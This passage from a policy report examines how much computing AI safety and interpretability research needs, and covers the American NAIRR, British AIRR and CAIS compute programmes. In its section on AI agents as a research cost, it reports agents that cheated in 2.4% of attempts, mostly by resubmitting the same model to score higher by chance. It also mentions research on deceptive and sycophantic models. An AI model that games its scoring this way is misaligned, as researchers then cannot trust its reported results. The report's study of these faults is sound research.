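The 13% of papers that focused on pre-training were the only category that used significantly more GPUs than the others. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Explainable AI, the category closest to interpretability, did not use significantly more. Academic and industry papers did not differ clearly in the number of GPUs they used, but companies dominated the top end when Hao and colleagues measured total processing speed.

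These figures are weakly supported, because a language model found the number of GPUs used in only 16.5% of the papers. Among the 312 papers in the survey, human readers found the number in 172, while the model found it in 116. If the model missed the same share across all the papers, about a quarter of them state the number. Many of those numbers are too low, since authors often leave out failed experiments and early tests.

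Papers from institutions with more processing speed also received more citations, while the number of GPUs mattered less. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation and professional networks could explain part of this. They also write that access to more compute makes publication in a top venue more likely, but their evidence is thin. Only one of the eight conferences releases its rejected papers. Those papers used somewhat less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

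Published papers cover only the projects that teams had enough hardware to complete. If a team dropped an idea because it needed 64 GPUs, there is no paper to count. The median of four GPUs could therefore mean that four are enough for most questions, or that researchers have given up on the questions that need more.

### Small models in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have mostly studied models well behind the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) identified the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a review of the field. They compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, even though far better open-weight models had come out by then.

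Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. Models of up to 70 billion parameters fit on the high-end GPUs that some labs own, but much larger models have to run across several machines, and researchers have to adapt their code to that setup. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had an interest in this explanation because they were building a shared service to remove the obstacle. Their sample also came from a single review, and when a model had no published score, they estimated one from similar models.

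Researchers also have scientific reasons to use small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, says that researchers mainly test a method on models of 1 or 2 billion parameters before scaling it up. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that larger models have too many interacting parts for anyone to inspect one at a time. More GPUs would help researchers run such a model but would not give them a method for understanding it.

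The 60.6% figure is now historical. Newer reviews describe a similar pattern but don't count papers. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, for example, reports that much of the detailed work has used small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks. Small models have improved so much that a new count using the same 40% threshold could look much better even if no researchers had moved to bigger machines. It would be better to measure how far the models in these papers lag behind the best open-weight model available at the time.

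A typical recent example is *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which tests models from 25 million to 8 billion parameters. One GPU was enough to train its version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. The results were consistent across that range, and the paper suggests they will hold for larger models. But the researchers had no access to the internals of frontier models, so they could not check this.

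### How many GPU-hours typical studies need

Some common kinds of interpretability research need very little compute. To probe a model, researchers run text through it, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from them, such as whether a sentence is true. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each therefore takes about 16,000 trillion operations. An Nvidia A100, a common GPU in universities, can do at most 310 trillion a second. At a third of that speed, it would finish in under three minutes.

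Sparse autoencoders need more compute. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands, and to reconstruct the original activations from those features. In the Top-k version, only a fixed number of features can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

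Training the autoencoder requires activations from a great deal of text. If a team uses 500 million tokens and the same 8-billion-parameter model, running the model takes 8 billion billion operations. With a layer 4,096 numbers wide and a list of 32,768 features, the autoencoder has about 270 million parameters. Training it takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which adds 0.8 billion billion. At a third of its top speed, an A100 would need about 24 hours for both steps. Running the language model takes up nearly all of that time, so the total time rises with the model's size. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about eight times as long on the same text.

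Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. It can take minutes or days, depending on the model and the amount of data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed about half an hour on one GPU for each attempt to correct a fault in a small model.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academics would need to reproduce the pre-training of Pythia, a family of open models. They timed a few training steps under many software settings and extrapolated. Pythia's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter version on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days with the best ones. They did not do the full training run and warn that it could take longer.

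The table shows how many days each example would take on four GPUs and what share of 1.4 million GPU-hours, a figure from the national AI computing programmes, it would use. The probing and autoencoder entries are based on the rough calculations above.

| Study | GPU-hours | Days on four GPUs | Share of 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing an 8-billion-parameter model | under 1 | under 0.02 | under 0.0001% |
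| Fine-tuning a small model (Chen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00004% |
| Training a quirk into a model (*The Model Organism Lottery*) | 16 | 0.17 | 0.001% |
| One sparse autoencoder, 8-billion-parameter model | 24 | 0.25 | 0.002% |
| Pre-training Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1,700 | 18 | 0.12% |
| Pre-training Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 6,600 | 69 | 0.5% |
| One full run in *Alignment Pretraining* | 20,000 | 208 | 1.4% |
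| One day on a frontier-scale cluster | 9.6 million | 100,000 | 690% |

The last row is based on the 200,000 superchips that the Centre for Future Generations proposed for a European laboratory. Each has two GPUs, so the whole cluster would use up 1.4 million GPU-hours in three and a half hours. A frontier training run takes far longer than a day, so academics could not repeat one with an allocation of this size.

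The rows are not strictly comparable, because newer chips do more computation per GPU-hour. For example, four H100s would train the smaller Pythia model in 8 days instead of 18. Projects also need more than one run. *The Model Organism Lottery* used about twelve times as many H100-hours in total as one of its longer runs.

Even so, there is a clear gap between the autoencoder and the first Pythia model. Someone with four GPUs for a week has 672 GPU-hours, which is enough for everything above that gap but nothing below it. This fits what Hao and colleagues found about pre-training papers. It also suggests that shared compute is most likely to change research agendas in studies of how training shapes a model's behaviour, which require training several models that differ in one respect.

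Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what is lost when few groups can run such comparisons. Researchers at first attributed the success of CLIP, an influential model that links images with text, to the design of its training objective. Later controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Researchers might have found this sooner if more groups had been able to train models.

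GPU-hours also don't show how many GPUs an experiment needs at once. The files of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, would alone fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs. A team that probed it for ten hours on sixteen larger GPUs would use 160 GPU-hours, or about 0.01% of the allocation. The team could hardly do the same work on four ordinary GPUs, however long it ran them. For interpretability research on the largest open models, a few hours on many connected GPUs may be more useful than months on a few GPUs.

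### Whether people or processors are scarcer

The best-known evidence against a compute shortage is a survey of AI researchers in the United States by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues ran the survey mostly in June 2022 and published the results in *Resource Democratization* (2024). From a list of about 31,000 people, they received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

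Of the survey respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. About half (52%) said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if their budget doubled, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects.

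The ratings are weak evidence about scarcity. Every project needs skilled people, so nearly everyone will call them important whether or not they are hard to find. Answers to the doubled-budget question are better evidence because they are about what researchers would do with more money. But doubling a small grant might pay for a student and would not pay for the dozens of GPUs that a large training run needs, so a researcher might sensibly choose the student even if a lack of compute ruled out the more ambitious project.

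Researchers may also choose questions that suit their hardware. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who works this way will report low use and few abandoned projects, regardless of what they might have done with a larger machine. Gelles and colleagues suggest that this kind of self-selection may be one reason why the heaviest users worried most about compute.

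But the respondent then said there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Little is lost if those projects are as valuable as the ones that need large machines, though that is doubtful for some AI safety questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a fault appears only in very large models can't find out by studying only small ones.

Other survey answers also suggest that compute affected what researchers did. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. A shortage may more often make a study smaller than stop it, though the smaller study can be worse. Another respondent complained that reviewers rejected papers for having too few experiments when the real problem was a lack of compute. The Conference on Language Modeling has since told its reviewers to bear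 in mind that most researchers lack large-scale compute, and to take a chance on some small-scale results.

The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer researchers worked on large language models, and it did not single out safety research. Its results show that lack of compute was not the main obstacle for most AI researchers in 2022, but it may have been for the minority who trained large models. Gelles and colleagues say that compute constrained progress on such models.

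If heavy users are the ones who most want more compute, they may also be the first to apply for shared machines. CSET warned in its 2023 report on the survey that providing large-scale compute could widen existing inequalities, and some later figures fit that concern. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The average user there therefore used only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. Most of the concentration comes from these universities having more users, although they also employ many of the people who would need the machines.

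Allen and Taufer think that researchers' time is scarce too. Someone with a heavy teaching load and no administrative help may not apply for a free machine, because writing the proposal and learning the system takes weeks they don't have. In the CSET survey, a few respondents wanted technical staff to help move their work to a government system. Compute and people are partly complements, so if a programme offers only GPUs, many of them may go to groups that already have engineers. A shortage of machines and a shortage of people who can use them may exist together, as the idle American supercomputers of the early 1980s suggest.

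### AI agents as a research cost

AI agents now do some of the work that the CSET respondents would have hired people to do. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and separate software scored every attempt.

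On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each. The agents did no better when they started from a human's idea.

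Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The agents worked on faults that existing tests could measure, but many problems in alignment research have no reliable test for agents to optimise against.

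A university group could do a great deal of this kind of safety research without a supercomputer. At half an hour each, 150 attempts take about 75 GPU-hours of training, less than a day on four GPUs, though testing the models takes more. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960.

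Other parts of the same study were much less accessible to academics. In one experiment, an agent wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. Only Anthropic could have provided that checkpoint. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each test would need many long runs. Half-hour attempts may not work for the faults that matter most.

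AI companies spend far more on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Fortune (2026) gives a figure of just over $600 for mid-August, so use roughly quadrupled in a few months if OpenAI counted both the same way. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. At Chen and colleagues' rate, $2,400 a day would keep 25 agents running around the clock. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $85,000 of AI in seven working weeks, which is the price Khandelwal and colleagues quoted in 2024 for a server with four A100s.

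OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and a large bill doesn't mean the research is better. The agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at three quarters of the more complex work on model-serving code. The cheap experiments on small models show that most academics can do useful work without matching this spending. But a group with no cloud budget may struggle to pay for even a few agents, and a grant of GPU-hours doesn't cover the fees for using a closed model.

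Fees for closed models were already a problem before agents became common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists these fees and GPU time among the costs that keep academics from using or repeating some interpretability methods. After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers often pay to use a company's model to describe what thousands of features mean.

Agents could also make GPUs scarcer. A researcher who once tested a single idea may now have 150 to test, each needing a GPU. If agents continue to do well without human direction, the shortage of talent that CSET found in 2022 could become a shortage of GPUs, at least where good tests exist. People would still have to design those tests and check for cheating.

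An operator of shared compute could supply agents as well as GPU-hours by running one copy of a large open-weight model for all its users. Keeping Kimi K3 running on eight large-memory GPUs, as in AMD's set-up, would take about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, or 5% of a 1.4-million-hour allocation.

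## The American and British national AI computing programmes

The United States and Britain both lend AI researchers public machines. The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mostly pools existing resources: supercomputers at federally funded centres, and cloud credits and models that companies donate. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of a few large supercomputers that the government paid for. Neither programme exists mainly for safety research. NAIRR put safe and trustworthy AI first in its opening call and gave it less prominence afterwards, while British calls have mostly favoured the use of AI in other sciences.

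### How the American pilot began

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot within 90 days, and NSF launched it in January 2024. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and charities as partners. The Department of Energy (DOE) contributed time on Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and NASA contributed datasets. According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, NSF planned to run the pilot for two years as a "proof of concept" for a full-scale NAIRR.

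NSF split the pilot into four parts. Most safety research would fall under NAIRR Open, which takes applications for machines, models and other resources. NAIRR Secure is for research on data that need protection, such as medical records. NAIRR Software helps researchers use the different systems together, and NAIRR Classroom supports teaching.

The first round gave access to only 35 projects, which DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced that May. A broader second call added resources that companies had donated. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. MeriTalk gives NSF's figure as more than 800 research projects, which probably leaves out the educators.

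In September 2026 NSF began to make the pilot permanent. It awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to lead an operations centre (Bruch 2026), with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The centre will run the NAIRR website, train and support users, and turn the successful parts of the pilot into what NSF calls "a sustained national capability". The award's $7 million a year would pay for staff but not for many new machines. Microsoft and NVIDIA together pledged $50 million to the pilot, and a permanent NAIRR will probably still need others to pay for hardware.

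### What the companies donated

Some companies let researchers use their donations for almost anything, and others named a topic. The table shows the main pledges that FedScoop describes.

| Donor | Pledge | Topic or group named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of time on its DGX cloud | None |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to models | None |
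| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers | Climate change |

Only OpenAI set aside money for safety research, and its credits could pay for a lot of testing. A sample application in a training session for NAIRR applicants prices GPT-4o output at $15 per million tokens, so $1 million would buy about 67 billion tokens. The credits buy only a model's answers, so researchers can use them to test how models behave but not to read activations.

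OpenAI also has an interest in what such researchers find. A researcher who used the credits to show that an OpenAI model deceives its users would be criticising the company that paid for the experiment. The NAIRR Pilot requires all results to be open and publishable, which makes it hard for a donor to insist on secrecy. Researchers who hope for more credits might still choose questions less likely to embarrass the donor.

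Microsoft named no topic at launch but later directed much of its support to the natural sciences. In August 2025 it offered up to three "grand challenge" projects as much as $3.5 million each in credits, according to the University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The maximum total, $10.5 million, is about ten times what OpenAI offered for safety. Microsoft also reserves servers with fast connections, designed for large jobs, for selected projects in AI for science, according to Microsoft Research's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (2025). It prefers teams that can start at once and keep the GPUs fully busy. A long training run can easily do that, but interpretability researchers often run a short experiment and study the result before choosing the next, which would leave their GPUs idle much of the time.

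### Whether donations make academics more dependent

Supporters of public compute often hope it will make academics less dependent on large AI companies, but donated resources could do the opposite. A group that writes its software for one company's cloud has a reason to stay there when the free credits run out. Companies can also stop donating. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), the training session for applicants, listed the donated services from NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause" in September 2025. NVIDIA's had been the largest part of the largest pledge in the table. Researchers may have used up what the companies promised, but anyone who had planned a project around those services would have had to find computing elsewhere.

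Donors also see some of the research plans. After reviewers select proposals, a committee with a representative from every provider matches them to resources. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to have their proposals hidden from the other partners. A team planning to look for flaws in a donor's model could therefore keep its proposal from the donor, but only by giving up all donated resources. NAIRR would still later publish the project's title and abstract.

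The usual reply is that public money alone won't buy enough hardware. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* urges NSF to form partnerships with vendors because the number of researchers who need computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. NAIRR's federal machines were modest for a country of America's size. In September 2025 five of them had Nvidia's H100 or the closely related Grace Hopper chip, about 1,360 in all, and the largest had 608. Britain's Isambard-AI alone has four times as many chips of this class as those five machines combined. NSF also gives users of its older ACCESS programme time on some of the NAIRR machines.

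This reply is more convincing for processors than for models. If a team studies an open-weight model, a donated GPU does the same calculations as a public one, and NVIDIA has little reason to care whether another company's model is honest. Buying the machine wouldn't remove the dependence on NVIDIA, which also made most of the federal GPUs on NAIRR's list, although a company can't withdraw a chip it has sold as easily as it can pause a cloud service. With model credits, the donor supplies the model being studied, so OpenAI's support for safety research carries more risk to independence than NVIDIA's much larger gift.

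These arguments do not show that NAIRR users have been less critical of donors. One test would be to compare what users with and without a company's credits publish about its models. But researchers who already liked the company might be more likely to apply for its credits, so even a clear difference would be hard to interpret.

### How American researchers apply

Michael and Middelkoop, who work for the university networking organisation Internet2, describe how researchers apply to NAIRR. A researcher based at an American university or another eligible organisation writes a proposal of up to three pages, covering the scientific goal, the computing needed and how the applicant worked that out, any help the team wants, and the team's experience. NAIRR accepts proposals at any time and reviews them about once a month, with at least two reviewers for each. The matching committee can then change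 the amount or type of resource. Applicants hear within three months. Those who are accepted get access one to three weeks later and must finish within a year.

The type of computing resource can matter as much as the amount. NAIRR offers several unusual AI chips as well as ordinary GPUs. A team that only needs to train or run a standard model may be able to use the unusual chips, but interpretability researchers would first have to check that their tools for reading and changing activations work on them.

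Reviewers consider how well a project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is feasible, and how soon it could make progress. They also want evidence that the team can work at the scale it proposes. Michael and Middelkoop describe a weak request for 18,000 hours on four-GPU servers, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team had used only about 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours for comparable experiments and didn't explain how it got from that figure to 72,000. A strong request multiplied 200 planned training runs by the 500 GPU-hours that a similar run had taken, then split the work between two machines.

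These are sensible ways to avoid wasting a scarce machine, but they favour research with predictable compute needs. A lab that has only had four GPUs can't easily show that it knows how to use 64. NAIRR has tried to fix this with start-up allocations, which let a team test one machine for up to three months. Teams need to submit only a short form, with an optional page of explanation, and NAIRR decides within two weeks. A start-up allocation might be enough to complete many interpretability studies.

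### Britain's machines and how it shares them

The £250 million first stage of AIRR paid for Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Isambard-AI fell from eleventh among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The government's page *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith as the Cambridge machine. Ministers have promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030.

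Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. If they ran constantly, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Researchers can apply for some of this time through a Gateway route, and small and medium-sized organisations have a Rapid Access route. The largest allocations come from competitive calls. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs one for academics, companies and public bodies. Its *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months.

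The upper limit is equivalent to 160 GPUs running for a year, or about 3% of the machine. It would cover 70 training runs of the kind in *Alignment Pretraining*, the study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover two and a half. That minimum is also about 260 times what *The Model Organism Lottery* used on H100s in total, so most interpretability studies are far too small for this call. A group could combine many small studies into one application or use the Gateway route instead. UKRI provides no money with the hours, so the group would still need other funding for salaries.

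UKRI asks each applicant to review up to five proposals from other teams, and anyone who misses the reviewing deadline loses their chance of an award. UKRI divides applicants into separate pools so that reviewers can't improve their ranking by marking a rival down. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, and a partial lottery can decide which middle-tier proposals receive the remaining hours. UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology make the final decision.

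This system may disadvantage safety researchers. If most applicants work on the sciences that UKRI has prioritised, a proposal about deception in language models may go to reviewers who study fusion or medicine. They could still recognise a well-designed project, but they might not know whether its question was new or important.

The government also reserves the right to pause a project when it needs the machine for high-priority work or an urgent national requirement. A team that saves checkpoints could resume its training run, but a pause would do more harm to a study with a deadline, such as a test that other researchers need before a company releases a model.

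An earlier British call moved much faster. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector researchers one week, from 30 June to 7 July, to answer 17 questions. Applicants had to have used GPUs for frontier AI research before and to show that they were held back by a lack of compute rather than a lack of expertise. Allen and Taufer worry that fast calls favour institutions with existing teams and partnerships, and their example is a DOE programme that allowed about six weeks. The Sovereign AI call would have suited a lab with a large experiment ready to run much better than one that needed time to think of a new question.

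### Where safety appears in the calls

The priorities in each call give safety researchers very different chances to make their case.

| Call | Priorities closest to safety | Other named priorities |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, first call, 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing, interpretability and alignment with societal values | Healthcare, environment and infrastructure, education (all secondary) |
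| NAIRR, a later call | AI safety, reliability, security and privacy | Cancer and health, agriculture, water and power, manufacturing, climate |
| NAIRR, September 2025 | Interpretability, security and trust | Scientific discovery, automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools, training |
| UK Sovereign AI, June 2025 | None by name | Fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, defence and national security |
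| UK open access | None by name | AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology |

The aims of the first NAIRR call came close to describing alignment research. They included better ways of "assuring that model functionality aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees". Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes a later call in which safety was one of several subject areas. By September 2025 the focus areas no longer included the word "safety". Interpretability remained, but it shared a focus area with AI methods for scientific discovery.

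Politics may explain part of the change, because the pilot began under Biden's executive order and continued under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But NSF said at the launch that its second call would be broader, so safety would probably have lost some prominence under any president. NAIRR still considers projects outside its focus areas, though only as a second priority.

In Britain, a safety team could have presented its work as fundamental AI research in the 2025 call. The open-access call has less room for such work because reviewers score how well each proposal fits UKRI's priority areas. One of these, AI for scientific discovery, includes new algorithms and software tools, so a team might apply with a tool for interpreting models that scientists use. A study of whether chatbots resist being shut down would be a poor fit. The British government supports alignment research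 in other ways, including the Alignment Project, but the omission of safety from the priority areas puts safety researchers at a disadvantage when they compete for the largest public allocations.

Priorities like these could change what researchers write in applications more than what they do. A group that already planned to study a medical model's activations could emphasise interpretability when applying to NAIRR and medicine when applying to UKRI. Officials might then report a rise in interpretability research even though no one had changed their plans.

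### Which projects count as safety research

NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of every project it supports, so anyone can count the safety projects. The count needs a rule that doesn't rely on labels such as "trustworthy". A reasonable rule would include a project only if its main question is how a model's internals produce its behaviour, how to make AI systems do what people intend, or how to test whether they do. A project that uses AI to study something else wouldn't count, even if the team promised a reliable tool.

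Announcements about the first 35 projects describe a mixture of subjects, although the call had put safe and trustworthy AI first. The University of Utah mentions research on the safety and security of language models and on privacy. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes one project on robotics and another on computer vision in hospitals. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*, three teams used its machines to build faster substitutes for large simulations, make tools for climate research and promote trustworthy AI for science. The research on language model safety would meet the rule, but most of the other projects probably wouldn't.

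Utah's own project is a harder case. Srikumar, a computer scientist there, received 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test ways of compressing language models without damaging what they have learned. Compression changes a model's weights, but the aim is to make the model smaller, so the rule would exclude the project. The project would count if he were testing whether compression made a model more likely to give dangerous answers.

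Microsoft describes the finalists for its grand-challenge awards in enough detail to apply the rule. Seven of them planned to develop better cement, predict crystal structures for carbon capture, find drugs for the nerve disease ALS, study Alzheimer's disease (two projects) and design computer chips (two projects). None of the seven counts as safety research. The closest is a chip-design project at the University of California San Diego, which would let AI agents adjust approved settings but not change the code arbitrarily. A looser rule that accepted any project about trust or security would include it. Microsoft had asked for projects in science and discovery, so this result is weak evidence about NAIRR as a whole.

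The awards also became more varied as the pilot grew. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes more than 150 of them, on subjects from AI innovation and cybersecurity to farming and wildfire detection. The number of safety projects could therefore have risen while their share of the awards fell. To judge whether NAIRR had changed the field, a researcher would need both figures, as well as the number of safety teams that were working on the same questions before their awards.

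Tice and colleagues did the safety research in *Alignment Pretraining* on Isambard, a British public machine at Bristol. So safety researchers can get time there even though the recent calls don't name their subject. But one successful project doesn't show how many similar teams were rejected or decided that applying wasn't worth the effort.

### What the evaluations measured

The British government has published an evaluation of AIRR's first stage by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for government infrastructure. The vast majority of users they surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

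Salmon reports no findings on whether users changed their research questions. The two-fifths figure comes closest, but a new product may come from a question the team already had. A survey of users also leaves out the people AIRR turned away. Some of them may have done the same research on another machine, in which case AIRR made less difference than its users believed.

London Economics also wrote a companion report on Britain's wider investments in AI compute, with a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of public spending. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, records a payment of £214,422.50 to the firm to develop a framework for quantifying such benefits, probably for this report. Economic returns are a poor measure of safety research, because the benefit of finding a dangerous fault that a company then fixes before release might be preventing an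 accident. Officials who judged AIRR mainly by products and revenue would have a reason to prefer projects other than safety research.

AIRR had enough capacity during the period that London Economics studied, but London Economics also saw signs that capacity was already limiting demand. More recently, the government has also been giving start-ups time on it through Sovereign AI, its venture fund. Academics may therefore find it harder to get time on the machines as more of them learn how to apply.

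A separate report by the consultancy Technopolis predicts that demand for AI compute will rise from between 33 and 40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Salmon also gives Technopolis's estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of current British demand for advanced computing. The two figures can't refer to the same demand, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The 15% may be based on the survey of compute users, which Technopolis thinks over-represents people who already use national machines. In any case, the forecast is too uncertain to show how much public compute academics will need.

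Technopolis did look at research subjects, using five years of publication records to see which disciplines were mentioning AI more often. Mentions rose most in the arts and humanities, by over 200%. This is evidence that scholars are using or discussing AI in more fields, but it doesn't show that public compute caused the change, since many historians could have started using AI with only a chatbot subscription.

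NSF's headline figures for NAIRR are counts of projects, partners and states. A better evaluation could compare the winning teams with teams whose proposals narrowly failed, who would be a more suitable comparison group than researchers who never applied. An evaluator could record what each team had worked on before the call for proposals, then check whether the winners moved further from their old subjects than the others did over the next few years.

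UKRI's partial lottery offers an even better comparison. If 40 proposals reached the middle tier and a random draw gave compute to 20 of them, the winners and losers should be similar on average. If the winners later began more new lines of research, the compute would be the most likely reason. The evaluator would need records of the draw, since officials make the final decision and might depart from its result. Some losers would also find GPUs elsewhere, which would make the effect of AIRR look smaller.

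The comparison would work best for the sciences that UKRI has prioritised. AI safety has no priority area of its own, so safety teams might make up only one or two of the 40, too few to show whether the compute had changed what they studied.

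## Computing reserved for AI safety research

A safety team that applies for time on a national machine has to compete with projects on fusion or medicine. It doesn't face this competition for computing reserved for safety work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends out a cluster only for such work. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers cloud credits along with research grants.

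### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its cluster in February 2023. It has 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, joined by a fast network, according to CAIS's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. CAIS lists the same number of GPUs on its main cluster page, so the cluster does not seem to have grown. Running constantly, it would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, roughly 5% of what Britain's Isambard-AI could supply, and on slower chips. One full training run of the kind in *Alignment Pretraining* would occupy the whole cluster for about a week.

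By November 2023, about 200 people had used the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the center's *AISN #28* (2023). A year later, the totals were about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024 (*AISN #45*, 2024).

If CAIS had divided the cluster equally among the first 63 projects, each would have had about four GPUs, the same number as the typical academic in the surveys. The projects did not all run at once, so the active ones had more. A team could also use many GPUs at once for a short time, which is hard for a team that has only four of its own.

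CAIS requires projects to be about the safety of machine learning, but considers other topics if applicants can justify them. When demand exceeded the cluster's capacity, CAIS paused applications and described its application form as "primarily for professors". It now accepts new outside users only if they hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the charity of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The charity's first safety programme, announced in February 2025, gave 27 projects more than $10 million in total and offered them time on the CAIS cluster and access to OpenAI's models.

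This rule gives new users salary money as well as GPUs, whereas UK Research and Innovation's large allocations don't cover salaries. But it also lets Schmidt Sciences' reviewers decide which new groups can apply. A researcher whose idea they reject gets neither the grant nor access to the cluster. This selection would affect any later comparison of users with non-users.

CAIS asked its users in 2023 what difference the cluster made. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without it, and the other 30% said it significantly sped up their research. A lab could truthfully give the first answer if it would otherwise have studied the same question with a smaller model or fewer tests, which is what many researchers in the CSET survey did when they ran short of compute. Users who hope to keep their access also have a reason to rate the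 cluster favorably.

### What the cluster's users studied

The public list of papers has just over 50 entries, a little under half of the 2024 total. The table groups some of them by subject.

| Subject | What the papers examine | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models carry out tasks, recall facts and represent honesty | Open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 70B |
| Behaviour | Deception, power-seeking, bias and privacy | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small game-playing agents |
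| Honesty | Ways to detect a model's lies | GPT-3.5 and open-weight models |
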